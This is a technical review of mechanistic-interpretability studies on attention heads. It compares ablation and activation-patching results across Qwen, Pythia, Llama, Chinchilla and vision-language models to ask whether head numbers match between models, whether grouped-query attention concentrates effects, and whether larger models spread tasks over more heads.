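One published comparison appears to show that head numbers correspond between models. In *Sparse Growing Transformer*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found very similar layer-by-head patterns in Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, two base models with 28 layers of 16 heads. The larger model's residual stream is twice as wide as the smaller one's 1,024 dimensions. Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers of 32 heads, showed a different pattern. Chen and colleagues conclude that the pattern is closely related to the architecture.

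Chen and colleagues measured attention entropy, not indirect effects. They used the same normalised entropy as for a head map, but computed it from a head's attention weights at the last token of the prompt. It is 0 if the head attends to a single token and 1 if it attends equally to all of them. A head that divides its attention equally between 10 of 100 tokens scores 0.5. They averaged this over 11 tasks, with 100 examples each. A head can spread its attention widely and still write nothing that affects the answer, so the entropy maps do not show which heads affect it. In the 0.6B model, disabling four heads with consistently high entropy did more damage than disabling random heads on almost every task tested, but this result covers only four of the model's 448 heads.

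The comparison also relies on the visual resemblance between two heat maps, much of which may come from how entropy varies across layers. In all three models, including Llama, average entropy falls sharply in the early layers, rises and declines in the middle, and rises again before a final drop. The shuffle test would show whether any resemblance remains once this layer pattern is removed. With 28 layers of 16 heads, the test could detect weak correlations, because chance correlations would typically be only about 0.05, or slightly more if heads in a group behave alike.

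If the heads do match by number, a shared architecture is not enough to explain it. Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists 8 KV heads per layer for both models, so each layer has 8! × 2⁸ = 10,321,920 equivalent orderings, and nothing would lead two independent training runs to the same one. Shared training data is not enough either. Zhang and Goldstein trained four small models with the Qwen3 architecture, using two random seeds and two datasets, and found matching weights only between models with the same seed. They suggest that models trained on the same data may develop similar attention features, but that would not give similar heads the same numbers.

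A common origin could make head numbers correspond between the two Qwen3 models. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, found that a model's random starting weights leave a trace that survives extensive training. Using the same seed for both Qwen3 models would probably not be enough, though, because their weight matrices have different shapes and the same sequence of random numbers would fill them differently. More plausibly, one model supplied the starting weights for the other, through pruning or growth. Qwen Team's account of pre-training mentions neither, and it describes distillation from larger models only in post-training, which base models do not undergo. But technical reports leave out a lot, and developers do make some small models by pruning larger ones, as with Llama-3.2-1B.

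The weights of the two Qwen3 models could settle the question. Zhang and Goldstein's method could be applied to them, as it detected the link between Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-1B despite their different widths. A general similarity score would not be enough. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) finds that models from one series look more alike anyway because they share an architecture and a training pipeline.

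The comparison could also use indirect effects. Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, made activation-patching maps of both Qwen3 base models for translation between English and ten other languages. They made two maps per model by restoring heads after corrupting either the language or the meaning of the example translations. If the strongest heads had the same numbers in both models on both maps, that would be good evidence of common ancestry, and the two models should then not count as independent evidence about where such heads develop.

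## Whether shared keys and values concentrate the effect

Da Silva and colleagues found no link between a model's type of attention and how well function vectors worked in it. Venkatesh, however, argues that the type of attention matters more than model size for how concentrated a circuit is, because sharing keys and values limits how much information a layer can move between tokens. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, each layer has two KV heads, so each token has two value vectors of 128 numbers per layer. In Pythia-1.4B, which uses MHA, each token has sixteen of the same length. A head can only pass on what is in the values, so a layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B has far fewer numbers to pass on, and losing one KV head removes half of them.

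### Pythia and Qwen2.5 compared

Venkatesh counted how many ablations, made in greedy order, it takes to destroy 80% of performance on three tasks in three Pythia models and three Qwen2.5 models (the Qwen2.5 models use GQA). For the first task, IOI, Venkatesh ranked heads by how much ablating each one lowered the logit difference on 20 sentences, then tested the cumulative ablations on 500 sentences. The second task used 200 sequences of random tokens. In each sequence, a pair of tokens occurs once and its first token returns at the end, so a model with working induction heads should predict the pair's second token.

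The third task was factual recall, with 493 prompts such as "The capital of France is", all with one-token answers. Each model was tested on the facts it recalled correctly, and again on the shared facts, which all three models in its family recalled correctly.

| Model | Attention | IOI | Induction | Facts the model knows | Shared facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | MHA | 5 | over 20 | 135 | 135 |
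| Pythia-1.4B | MHA | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | MHA | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | GQA | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GQA | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GQA | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

The gap between the families is small on IOI and mostly large on the other two tasks. Model size does not explain the gap, since Qwen2.5-7B has five times as many parameters as Pythia-1.4B but needs 6 ablations on induction, while Pythia-1.4B needs 22. Venkatesh concludes that architecture predicts concentration better than parameter count does, and that large models with GQA may be easier to study than researchers assume.

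Two further results support the same conclusion. On IOI, ablating only the top head removed 137.5%, 175.3% and 89.6% of the logit difference in the three Qwen2.5 models, from smallest to largest. A value above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name after the ablation. Each Qwen2.5 model also had the same top head for both sets of facts, whereas the top head changed from one in layer 12 to one in layer 23 in Pythia-1.4B, and from one in layer 4 to one in layer 16 in Pythia-6.9B.

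Some of the Pythia counts are less informative than they seem. On the induction test, Pythia-160M does 7.7 nats (units of natural logarithm) worse than random guessing, so it has no ability on this test for ablation to remove. Pythia-6.9B needs 4 ablations on the facts it knows and 93 on the shared ones, but part of this increase may come from easier questions rather than a more distributed mechanism. Accuracy falls only when a correct answer loses its lead, and the average logit gap was larger on the shared facts (1.098 against 0.647).

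Another pair of results is hard to reconcile. Ablating all of layer 16 in Pythia-6.9B reportedly reduces the model's accuracy on the 357 facts it knows by 100%, but ablating any single layer reduces its accuracy on the 84 shared facts by no more than 30%. The shared facts are by definition among the 357, so a model that gets all 357 wrong must also get the 84 wrong.

The number of ablations reported for Qwen2.5-0.5B on factual recall is also inconsistent. It is one in the results table, but eight in one part of the text and one in another. Ablating layers 0 and 4 together left 12.7% accuracy. If that is a share of all 493 prompts, of which the model normally gets 54% right, the damage is 77%. It would be odd for a single ablation to do more damage than that, so eight seems more likely. The discrepancy affects the "phase transition" that Venkatesh describes between 0.5B and 1.5B, above which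 one ablation in layer 0 is enough. If one ablation is already enough at 0.5B, the transition changes only the location of the top head, from layer 4 to layer 0.

### Ablating six or seven query heads at once

An ablation in Qwen2.5 also removes more than an ablation in Pythia does. The intervention zeroes the values of a KV head, which in a GQA model are shared by a group of query heads. Each ablation therefore silences six query heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B and seven in the other two models. Venkatesh acknowledges this and treats the resulting bottleneck as a real property of GQA.

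The published list of the five strongest IOI heads makes the problem visible:

| Model | Five strongest heads on IOI | KV group they belong to |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 23-0, 23-1, 23-2, 23-3, 23-4 | 23-0 to 23-6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0-6, 0-7, 0-8, 0-9, 0-10 | 0-6 to 0-11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0-1, 0-2, 0-3, 0-4, 0-5 | 0-0 to 0-6 |

In each of these models, the five strongest heads all belong to one KV group, so the list appears to contain a single KV head counted five times. By contrast, the five strongest heads in each Pythia model are in five different layers. The top heads for factual recall in Qwen2.5 (4-7, 0-6 and 0-0) are each the first query head in their group. This would be expected if all the heads in each group had tied and the software had picked the lowest-numbered one.

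Counting query heads instead of ablations changes the picture on IOI:

| Model | Ablations for 80% damage | Query heads silenced | Share of the model's query heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | 5 | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 7 | 2.1% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1.8% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 3 | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 7 | 0.9% |

By this count, the effect looks more concentrated in the two larger Pythia models than in the Qwen2.5 models of similar size. However, the Qwen2.5 numbers are upper limits, because the experiment ablates all the query heads in a group together and cannot show whether just one of them produces the whole effect.

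On induction, the advantage of Qwen2.5 becomes uncertain. Ablating the same KV head twice adds no damage, so a count of six must involve two to six different KV heads. These correspond to 12 to 36 query heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 14 to 42 in Qwen2.5-7B, and both ranges include the Pythia counts of 22 and 28.

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* describes a similar problem in GPT-2. If code zeroes part of the attention output after the output matrix has mixed the heads, it removes a combination of all the heads, but the result is labeled as one head's. In both cases, readers cannot tell from the head number on the map how much of the model the experiment removed.

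### Whether removing layer 0 breaks the model

Group size cannot explain most of the gap on factual recall, where silencing six or seven query heads in Qwen2.5 does as much damage as ablating 36 to 135 heads in most of the Pythia tests. But in the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the top KV head for this task is in layer 0, and zeroing it may simply break the model. Layer 0 heads read the embeddings directly, and every later layer builds on their output, including the constant part that zero ablation removes.

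The results fit this explanation quite well. In Qwen2.5-1.5B the second KV head of layer 0 ranks highest on both IOI and factual recall, and in Qwen2.5-7B the first KV head of that layer does. Tracking names in a sentence and recalling that gold has the symbol Au are very different tasks, so it would be surprising if one KV head in the first layer specialised in both. The same head matters for easy and hard facts, which Venkatesh sees as a sign of a stable circuit, but a broken model would also fail on both kinds.

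After the layer-0 ablation, Qwen2.5-1.5B answers about 8 of the 493 prompts correctly and Qwen2.5-7B about 24. These figures are reported for one KV head in the text but for all the heads in the layer in the table, so it is unclear how many heads were ablated.

As a control, Venkatesh ablated a random head from the middle layers, which did no damage. This shows that zeroing a KV head does not always ruin the model, but it does not test whether zeroing any KV head in layer 0 would. A better control would zero the other KV heads in layer 0. The ablated model should also be tested on ordinary text and unrelated tasks.

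*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) shows why ablations should also be tested on ordinary text. It ablates sets of heads that help a model predict a repeated block of random tokens, and compares them with random sets of the same size and random sets from the same layers. In one case the ablation removed 108.5% of the gain from repetition, but it also raised the loss on natural text by 4.8 nats. This increase divides the typical probability of the correct next token by about 120, so those heads were doing much more than handling repetition.

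*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) is the study closest to the missing control. It zeroes individual query heads in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, which all use GQA, and tests six families of prompts: arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates, clock times and facts. A head's score for a family is the damage that zeroing it does to that family minus the largest damage it does to any other. The top five heads for each family fill 30 places per model. Layer-0 heads take 12 of these places in Qwen2.5, 2 in Llama and 3 in Mistral, compared with about one per model if layer made no difference.

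Layer 0 seems unusually important in Qwen2.5, even when an experiment removes one query head at a time. On facts, four of the top five heads are in layer 0, and those four come from two KV groups. But the other two models also share keys and values, so sharing them does not produce the pattern on its own.

The damage is also fairly general. In Qwen2.5, at least two of the top five heads for each of facts, comparisons and dates are in layer 0, and Quirke found that ablating the top five together for any of these families also damaged other families. The damage was selective for arithmetic, digits and times, which each have at most one layer-0 head in the top five. In Mistral, zeroing head 0-29 lowers the log probability of correct arithmetic answers by 0.877, but does almost exactly as much damage to another family.

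Llama 8B, like Qwen2.5, has a fragile first layer. *Stochastic Sparse Attention for Memory-Bound Inference* (2026) degrades one layer at a time by making each query attend to a single randomly sampled token. Llama 8B was extremely sensitive to this only in its first layer, while DeepSeek 7B was most sensitive in layers 12 to 18 and tolerated it well in the early layers.

### Results from patching

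Patching could settle whether layer-0 heads carry anything specific to the task, because it measures something different from ablation. Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, makes the difference exact for an idealised model in which each component adds its own term to the output. Let $\alpha_A$ and $\alpha_B$ be how active a component is on prompts A and B, and $\beta$ how far one unit of activity moves the output. During a run on prompt B, the two interventions change the output by

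$$\text{patching from A: } \beta(\alpha_A - \alpha_B), \qquad \text{zero ablation: } -\beta\,\alpha_B$$

A head that is almost equally active on both prompts can thus be necessary and still have almost no indirect effect.

Khemais also ran activation patching on IOI in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the post-trained version of one of Venkatesh's models. For each of five pairs of prompts that swap who gave an item to whom, a greedy search selected up to six components from 336 query heads and 28 MLPs. Six components recovered at least 96% of the difference in four pairs and 67% in the fifth.

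Head 25-9 was among the six for all five pairs, and head 19-6 for four of them. The other 16 components each appeared for one to three pairs. The two recurring heads are at depths of 0.89 and 0.68, close to the depths of the name movers and S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small. Under ablation, by contrast, the five strongest heads were all in layer 0. The change of intervention is a more likely cause of this difference than post-training, though post-training could account for some of it. When Khemais zeroed the same components instead of patching them, the size of the effect differed by 0.22 to 0.85, on a scale where 1 is full recovery.

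The prompts may matter too. In one of these pairs, the model preferred the correct name by 8.20 logits. The average lead in Venkatesh's experiment was 1.37 logits for Qwen2.5-1.5B and between 0.29 and 0.79 for the other five models. When the lead is this small, even a moderate general disturbance can remove 80% of it.

Quirke directly patched head 0-0, the layer-0 head in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that is most selective for questions about clock times. Its KV group ranked first in Venkatesh's ablations of the base model. Restoring the head's normal output over the prompt repairs 82% of the damage from ablating it. Patching its output from a time-addition question into a time-subtraction question raises the log probability of the addition answer by 1.209, but this is less than the 1.338 rise when the output comes from another prompt with the same operation as the target. The head seems to carry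 broad information about the prompt that the model needs, rather than the choice between adding and subtracting.

Other patching studies give early layers a larger role in factual recall. In *Beyond Importance*, Guo, Du and Chen (2026) compare zeroing a component's activation with replacing it. In both Qwen2.5-1.5B and GPT-2 small, they find an early-layer component that carries content about the relation in the question. Since GPT-2 small uses MHA, this kind of early processing does not require shared keys and values.

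In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) compared a broader set of 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. They added noise to the subject of a factual prompt and restored the attention or MLP output of one layer at a time. Restoring early attention had a large effect in the Qwen2.5 models, while the early MLPs mattered more in most GPT and Llama 3 models. These results support the idea that Qwen2.5 relies unusually heavily on early attention, but they count against GQA as the cause, because Llama 3 also uses GQA. Choe and colleagues reach the same conclusion and also rule out the number of heads and the width of the MLPs as sufficient explanations.

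The comparison does not confirm the layer-0 bottleneck either, because the effect of attention in Qwen2.5-1.5B was concentrated in the fourth layer. The family pattern also has exceptions, since early attention mattered in GPT-2 large, and in Llama 3.2 3B when Choe and colleagues zeroed outputs instead of restoring them. DeepSeek made its models in the study by further training Qwen and Llama models, and most of them resemble the model they came from. This suggests that the difference between families comes from pre-training, or from some architectural detail other than GQA.

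Xu and colleagues also found the significant heads in the middle to late layers of Qwen2.5 when they ran a patching experiment on the reverse-dictionary task. No patching experiment has yet reproduced the finding of a single dominant KV head in layer 0.

Removing one query head at a time also makes GQA models look less concentrated. Gema and colleagues ablated retrieval heads by replacing each head's query with a fixed average, which leaves the shared values and the rest of the group intact. In Qwen3-8B, ablating the top five heads lowered the answer score from 0.401 to 0.321, a 20% loss, and an 80% loss required ablating somewhere between 6 and 50 heads. Performance on general knowledge and arithmetic stayed near normal, a kind of control that the layer-0 result lacks. The study includes no MHA model, so it cannot show whether more heads would have to be ablated in one to produce the same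 loss.

### A fair comparison

Venkatesh concedes that Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe, and that isolating the effect of GQA would require matched models trained with and without it. These models could have the same layers, data and 16 query heads per layer, and differ only in whether they have 16, 8, 4 or 2 KV heads. Training each with several random seeds would show how much the counts vary by chance. Fewer KV heads also mean fewer parameters, so a second set of models could have wider MLPs to make up the difference. It would take less compute to start from one trained MHA model, merge its keys and values into groups and train it further, as Ainslie and colleagues did, and train the original for equally long as a control.

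The main test would remove equal numbers of query heads from each model by replacing their outputs with their averages, leaving the values unchanged, and plot the damage against the number removed. If sharing keys and values concentrates a task in fewer query heads, the damage should rise faster in the GQA models, and faster still in those with larger groups. If the curves coincide, GQA has not changed how many query heads the task depends on.

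A separate test would be to ablate whole KV heads. If a KV head serves eight query heads, a fair comparison is to ablate eight heads in one layer of the MHA model, once with the eight whose ablation does the most damage and once with a random eight. For both tests, the researcher would measure the loss on ordinary text and make a patching map from prompts that differ only in the information the task requires. The maps would show whether necessary heads also have large indirect effects.

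Part of this needs no new training. A researcher could ablate heads 0-6 to 0-11 of Qwen2.5-1.5B separately on the original IOI prompts. If ablating a single head still makes the model prefer the wrong name, the count of one is correct for that model. If all six must be ablated together to do this, the count should be six, compared with two for Pythia-1.4B.

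## Whether larger models spread the effect over more heads

Larger models usually have more attention heads. Llama 2 7B has 1,024, and Llama 2 70B has five times as many, 5,120. Researchers who say that a larger model spreads a task over more heads may mean that its strongest head has a smaller effect, that it needs more heads for the task, or that it needs a larger fraction of its heads. Some of these can be true and others false for the same two models.

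In a hypothetical model with 100 heads, five heads have an effect of 0.10 each and the rest have none, for a total of 0.50. The table shows four ways a model with 1,000 heads could have the same total.

| Model | Heads with an effect | Effect of each | Fraction of all heads | Share of the total in the top 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 5 | 0.100 | 5% | 40% |
| Large, A | 5 | 0.100 | 0.5% | 100% |
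| Large, B | 20 | 0.025 | 2% | 100% |
| Large, C | 50 | 0.010 | 5% | 40% |
| Large, D | 100 | 0.005 | 10% | 20% |

Model B's strongest head is weaker than the small model's, and model B uses four times as many heads, so its effect looks more spread out. However, those heads are a smaller fraction of its total, so the effect is more concentrated by that measure.

If $N$ heads share an effect evenly, each has $1/N$ of it. In model C, ten heads with a tenth of the effect each replace every strong head of the small model, so the fraction of heads that carry the effect is unchanged. A drop in the strongest head's effect is therefore expected from adding heads, unless the effect shrinks by a clearly larger or smaller factor than the number of heads grows.

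Yin and Steinhardt took the top 2% of heads in every model, following Todd and colleagues, to separate the heads that matter from the many weak ones. This is a reasonable way to choose heads for further tests, but it cannot show whether larger models need a larger fraction of their heads, because it selects 2 heads from the small model and 20 from each large one regardless of how many have an effect. The share of the total effect in the top 2% would help answer the question, as the last column shows, but neither study reports it.

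### The effect of the strongest head

Todd and colleagues observed that a model's highest average indirect effect (AIE) tends to drop slightly as model size increases, and noted that larger models also have more heads.

| Model | Heads | Highest AIE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 448 | 0.053 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,024 | 0.047 |
| Llama 2 70B | 5,120 | 0.037 |

From Llama 2 7B to 70B, the number of heads rises fivefold, but the highest AIE falls by only 21%. If the same total effect had been divided among five times as many heads, the highest AIE would have fallen to about 0.009, a quarter of its actual value in the 70B model. So unless the total effect also grew a lot, the strongest head exceeds the average head by a larger factor in the 70B model, even though its AIE is smaller.

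Part of the drop in the highest AIE may come from how the effect is measured. On six tasks, Llama 2 70B gets only 47.7% of the shuffled prompts wrong, compared with 60.9% for GPT-J, so its heads have less room to improve its answers. Dividing the highest AIE by this share gives 0.087 for GPT-J and 0.078 for Llama 2 70B, a drop of 11% instead of 30%. This correction is crude because the share is based on accuracy while the AIE is based on probability, and the AIE covers more than these six tasks. Todd and colleagues also averaged only over the tasks that each model could do, so the set of tasks can differ between models.

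"Function Vectors in Large Language Models" found that function vectors have the strongest effects in the largest models. But it used more heads to build the vectors for larger models, so this result cannot show whether larger models need more heads.

The AIE shows no clear trend with size across Yin and Steinhardt's 12 models, which range from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Two mid-sized models, Pythia 1B and 1.4B, have the highest scores, while the smallest and largest, Pythia 70M and Llama 2 7B, both have low scores. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that Pythia 70M may be too small for FV heads to develop and that something in Llama 2's architecture may lower its scores, but they tested neither idea.

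Induction scores vary less. The highest score rises slightly with model size, while the mean over the top 2% of heads falls. The mean could fall without any head becoming weaker, because the top 2% is a single head in Pythia 70M and about 20 heads in Pythia 6.9B. If the larger model had only ten strong induction heads, the roughly ten weaker heads in its top 2% would lower the mean.

### FV heads and induction heads in larger models

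Yin and Steinhardt replaced the outputs of 1% to 20% of a model's heads with averages and measured its accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. In Pythia 70M, ablating function vector (FV) heads and ablating induction heads reduced accuracy by similar amounts. In larger models, ablating FV heads reduced accuracy more, and the difference grew with model size.

Some heads score highly as both induction heads and function vector (FV) heads, so Yin and Steinhardt repeated the experiment with these heads left out of the ablations. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads outside the top 2% of FV heads then did about as much damage as ablating random heads, whereas ablating FV heads that were not also top induction heads did more.

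The result depends on the task. Yin and Steinhardt also measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of an ordinary text than the 50th, which shows how much it gains from a longer context. On this measure, induction heads mattered more than FV heads in the models with more than 345 million parameters, although the difference was smaller in larger models.

These ablations compare two kinds of head and do not measure how many heads a task needs. The gap can widen because induction heads become less important for the tasks, even if FV heads matter as much as before. A small model may also get so few answers right that neither ablation can lower its accuracy much. The results provide some evidence against a very even spread in the larger models, because removing a small percentage of the heads would do little harm if the effect were spread that evenly.

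Yin and Steinhardt note that the AIE does not follow the same trend as the ablations. The two can differ because the AIE measures how much one head restores on a shuffled prompt, whereas the ablations remove many heads at once on an intact prompt.

### Head dimension as an alternative to size

Head dimension, the length of a head's query, key and value vectors, might explain the high scores of Pythia 1B and 1.4B. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that FV heads are stronger in models whose head dimension is large relative to their number of parameters. As further evidence, they report that adding function vectors to shuffled prompts recovered most of the lost accuracy in nearly every model, but not in Pythia 2.8B, whose head dimension is unusually small for its size.

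| Model | Heads | Head dimension | Result for FV heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 384 | 64 | no unusually high AIE |
| Pythia 1B | 128 | 256 | high maximum AIE |
| Pythia 1.4B | 384 | 128 | high maximum AIE |
| Pythia 2.8B | 1,024 | 80 | function vector fails to restore accuracy |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1,024 | 128 | function vector restores most of it |

Pythia 1B supports the conjecture only weakly. It has fewer heads than Pythia 160M, so each head may have a larger effect because the total is divided among fewer of them. Pythia 1.4B is better support because it has the same 24 layers of 16 heads as Pythia 410M, but the heads are wider. The 2.8B and 6.9B models also have the same number of layers and heads as each other. But in both pairs, the model with wider heads is also larger in other ways, so the comparisons cannot isolate the effect of head width.

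*Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* does isolate it, though for a different behaviour. Its models have the same number of parameters and training data, but some have many narrow heads and others have a few wide ones. The table gives averages over three training runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter models. The head counts include only layers that attend to the whole text, since the other layers attend to just the last 512 tokens. The final column is the average score, out of 100, on 13 tasks with up to 262,144 tokens of text.

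| Head dimension | Heads | Retrieval heads | Fraction | Long-context score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 96 | 7.0 | 7% | 31.3 |
| 256 | 48 | 8.3 | 17% | 35.5 |
| 512 | 24 | 6.3 | 26% | 41.2 |

The number of retrieval heads hardly changes, while their fraction more than triples, so how similar these models appear depends on which measure a researcher uses. If the same holds for other kinds of head, adding heads to a model would lower the fraction that a task uses without changing how many it uses.

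Models with wider heads also score higher on retrieval. The 0.6B models' scores vary a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 3.6 to 7.8, but the 3B models rank in the same order, scoring 35.9, 36.7 and 50.9 from the narrowest heads to the widest. This agrees with Yin and Steinhardt's conjecture in that wider heads seem to do more.

This is only limited support for the conjecture about FV heads. The study identifies retrieval heads by where they attend and what the model outputs, and does not measure their indirect effects. On tasks with short texts, which are closer to those used for FV heads, head dimension made little difference. The benefit also seems to come mainly from longer queries and keys, which determine where a head attends. Lengthening only the values, which determine how much information a head can pass on, gave an average score of 31.3, no better than narrow heads. An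 FV head has to pass on information about a task, so one might have expected the values to matter more.

Some of the benefit comes from changes outside the heads. When the attention matrices were kept fixed during the training on long texts, scores still rose by 7.4 points in the models with the widest heads, but they did not rise in those with the narrowest. Other parts of the model, such as the MLPs, must have adapted better when the heads were wide.

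Most families of open models keep the head dimension fixed and add heads as they grow. Comparing two sizes from one of these families therefore cannot separate the effect of model size from the effect of the number of heads.

### Circuits in the Pythia models

Tigges and colleagues come closest to counting the heads a task needs at different model sizes. They looked for circuits in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters on four tasks: IOI, completing a year so that it comes after an earlier one, making a verb agree with its subject, and choosing "he" or "she" to match a name.

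They scored every connection with EAP-IG, then searched for the smallest set of top-scoring connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. To test a set, they replaced the activations on all other connections with those from a corrupted prompt. All the models except the 70M one ended training with similar performance on these tasks, so 80% is a similar level of performance for most of them.

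Larger models tend to have larger circuits, measured by the number of attention heads and MLPs in the circuit. Tigges and colleagues averaged circuit size over each model's training checkpoints and found that its correlation with model size was 0.9 for the years task, 0.72 for both IOI and verb agreement, and 0.6 for pronouns.

These figures are weaker evidence than they appear. The Pythia suite has only six models in this range, so a correlation has to exceed 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, and only the correlation for the years task does. The circuits for verb agreement and pronouns also consist mostly of MLPs, so their size is weak evidence about heads. The average over checkpoints includes early ones at which a model could not yet do the task, and Tigges and colleagues consider the circuits from those checkpoints mostly meaningless.

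A positive correlation also doesn't show whether the circuits take up a larger fraction of the model. Pythia 70M has 48 heads and 6 MLPs, while Pythia 2.8B has 1,024 heads and 32 MLPs, about 20 times as many components. A circuit that grew from 20 components to 100 would shrink from 37% of the model to 9%. Across the six models, the total number of components has a correlation of 0.90 with the number of parameters. Circuits that always contained the same fraction of a model would therefore give a correlation of 0.90, the same as for the years task.

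The circuits keep doing similar things even when the heads in them change. In Pythia 160M, head 4-6 began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens of training and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. Head 5-9 was the model's main successor head (a head that raises the probability of the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday"), but it stopped acting as one near the end of training, just as head 11-0 started. The model's performance stayed about the same.

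Tigges and colleagues tested whether the method of solving IOI also stayed the same. They used path patching on three steps of the circuit: detecting the repeated name, sending the signal from the S-inhibition heads, and outputting the answer. For each step, they divided the effect of the heads known to perform it by the effect of all the heads that could. This share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the output step, throughout training and in models from 160M to 2.8B parameters.

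The circuit in Pythia 160M lacks the duplicate-token heads found in the larger models. Circuit membership also changed less during training in larger models. But the circuits are broadly similar across sizes, which suggests that a larger model can use more heads to solve the task with the same steps.

Venkatesh's ablation counts for indirect object identification (IOI) in the same model family do not rise steadily with model size. This is consistent with the growth in circuit size, because a larger circuit can still depend on a few heads at one of its steps.

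### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla 70B

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied how Chinchilla 70B answers multiple-choice questions, which requires it to turn the right answer into the letter A, B, C or D. The model has 80 layers of 64 heads, or 5,120 heads in total, so it should be a good test of whether large models need a large fraction of their heads for one task.

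Lieberum and colleagues first measured each component's direct contribution to the logit of the correct letter, relative to its average contribution to all four letters. Over 128 questions, 45 components supplied 80% of the total positive contribution. Thirty-two were heads, or 0.6% of the heads in the model, and 13 were MLPs. They then patched all 45 together, inserting their activations from one question into a run on another. The model mostly switched to the first question's answer, recovering most of its normal accuracy.

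These 45 components are only the last part of the circuit, because measuring direct contributions misses heads that act through other heads. When Lieberum and colleagues patched the 45 one at a time, the two with the largest direct contributions had much smaller total effects, while head 24-18 had a very large total effect. That head carries information about the correct answer to the heads that select its letter. Further upstream, MLPs in the early and middle layers supply information about the letters themselves. The whole circuit is larger than 45 components, but Lieberum and colleagues do not report how many it has.

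In GPT-2 small, the three name mover heads that write the answer in the indirect object identification (IOI) task are 2.1% of all heads. Chinchilla uses about ten times as many heads to write its answer, but they are a smaller fraction of its total. This comparison only illustrates that the number of heads can rise while their share falls, because the tasks and the criteria for including a head differ.

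A comparison within the Chinchilla family would be better, but the smaller models cannot do the task. When asked for the letter of the correct answer, the 1B model was right 25% of the time and the 7B model 26%, no better than guessing, while the 70B model was right 68% of the time. The 7B model did a little better when scored on the text of the answers, so it seems to have some of the knowledge but not the ability to match an answer to its letter.

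### More heads at the same model size

Stöhr, Kniesel and Ropinski (2026), in *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction*, compared three vision-language models of similar size with very different numbers of heads. They asked each model where one object was relative to another, such as whether a dog was above or below a table. The corrupted image showed the same objects with their positions swapped. They restored each head in turn from the original image, and scaled the change in the logit difference so that 1 means a full return to the original answer.

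They then ranked the heads by this score and replaced the outputs of the top ones with averages, replacing more heads until less than 10% of the original logit difference remained. The table gives the median number of heads this took over 12 sets of images.

| Model | Heads in the language model | Highest recovery from one head | Heads ablated for 90% loss | Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 272 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.4% |
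| Ministral3-3B | 832 | 0.32 | 7 | 0.8% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 1,152 | 0.26 | 12 | 1.0% |

In the models with more heads, the strongest head has a smaller effect, and both the number and the fraction of heads needed are larger. Multiplying the highest recovery by the number of heads gives 272, 266 and 300, so the strongest head's effect is roughly inversely proportional to the number of heads across the three models.

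This could be a coincidence, since there are only three models, and they come from different developers with different training data. Gemma's fraction is also the lowest possible, since one head out of 272 is 0.4%. Gemma was the least accurate of the three at the task, averaging 69.4%, compared with 85% for Ministral and 96.5% for InternVL. It was at chance on the two sets where it had to tell "in front" from "behind", and the counts there rose to 11 and 31 heads.

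Although Gemma's count is one, its other heads also affect its answers. On some sets of images, ablating the top head made the opposite answer the more likely one, because other heads contributed to that answer. Stöhr and colleagues also kept only the top heads and ablated the rest. The models then retained more than half of the original logit difference only when 71% to 100% of their heads were intact. By this standard, the task is spread over most of the heads in all three models, even though ablating 1% of them is enough to destroy performance.

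All of these counts come from adding heads in order of their individual effects. Yan and colleagues found that a group chosen this way falls further short of the best group in some larger models, so the counts for models with more heads may be somewhat too high.

### Comparing the studies

| Study | Models | Measure | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Todd and colleagues | 6B to 70B | Highest AIE | Falls slightly with size |
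| Yin and Steinhardt | 70M to 7B | Highest AIE | No clear trend |
| Yin and Steinhardt | 70M to 7B | Damage from ablating FV heads compared with induction heads | Gap widens with size |
| Tigges and colleagues | 70M to 2.8B | Heads and MLPs in a circuit that keeps 80% of performance | Rises with size |
| Venkatesh | Pythia, 160M to 6.9B | Ablations that destroy 80% of IOI performance | No steady rise |
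| Lieberum and colleagues | 70B | Heads among the components with 80% of the positive direct contribution | 0.6% of heads, no size comparison |
| Stöhr and colleagues | 3B to 4B | Highest recovery from one head | Falls as head number rises |
| Stöhr and colleagues | 3B to 4B | Heads ablated for 90% loss | Number and fraction rise with head number |
| *Head Dimension Matters* | 0.6B and 3B | Retrieval heads | Number steady, fraction falls as head number rises |

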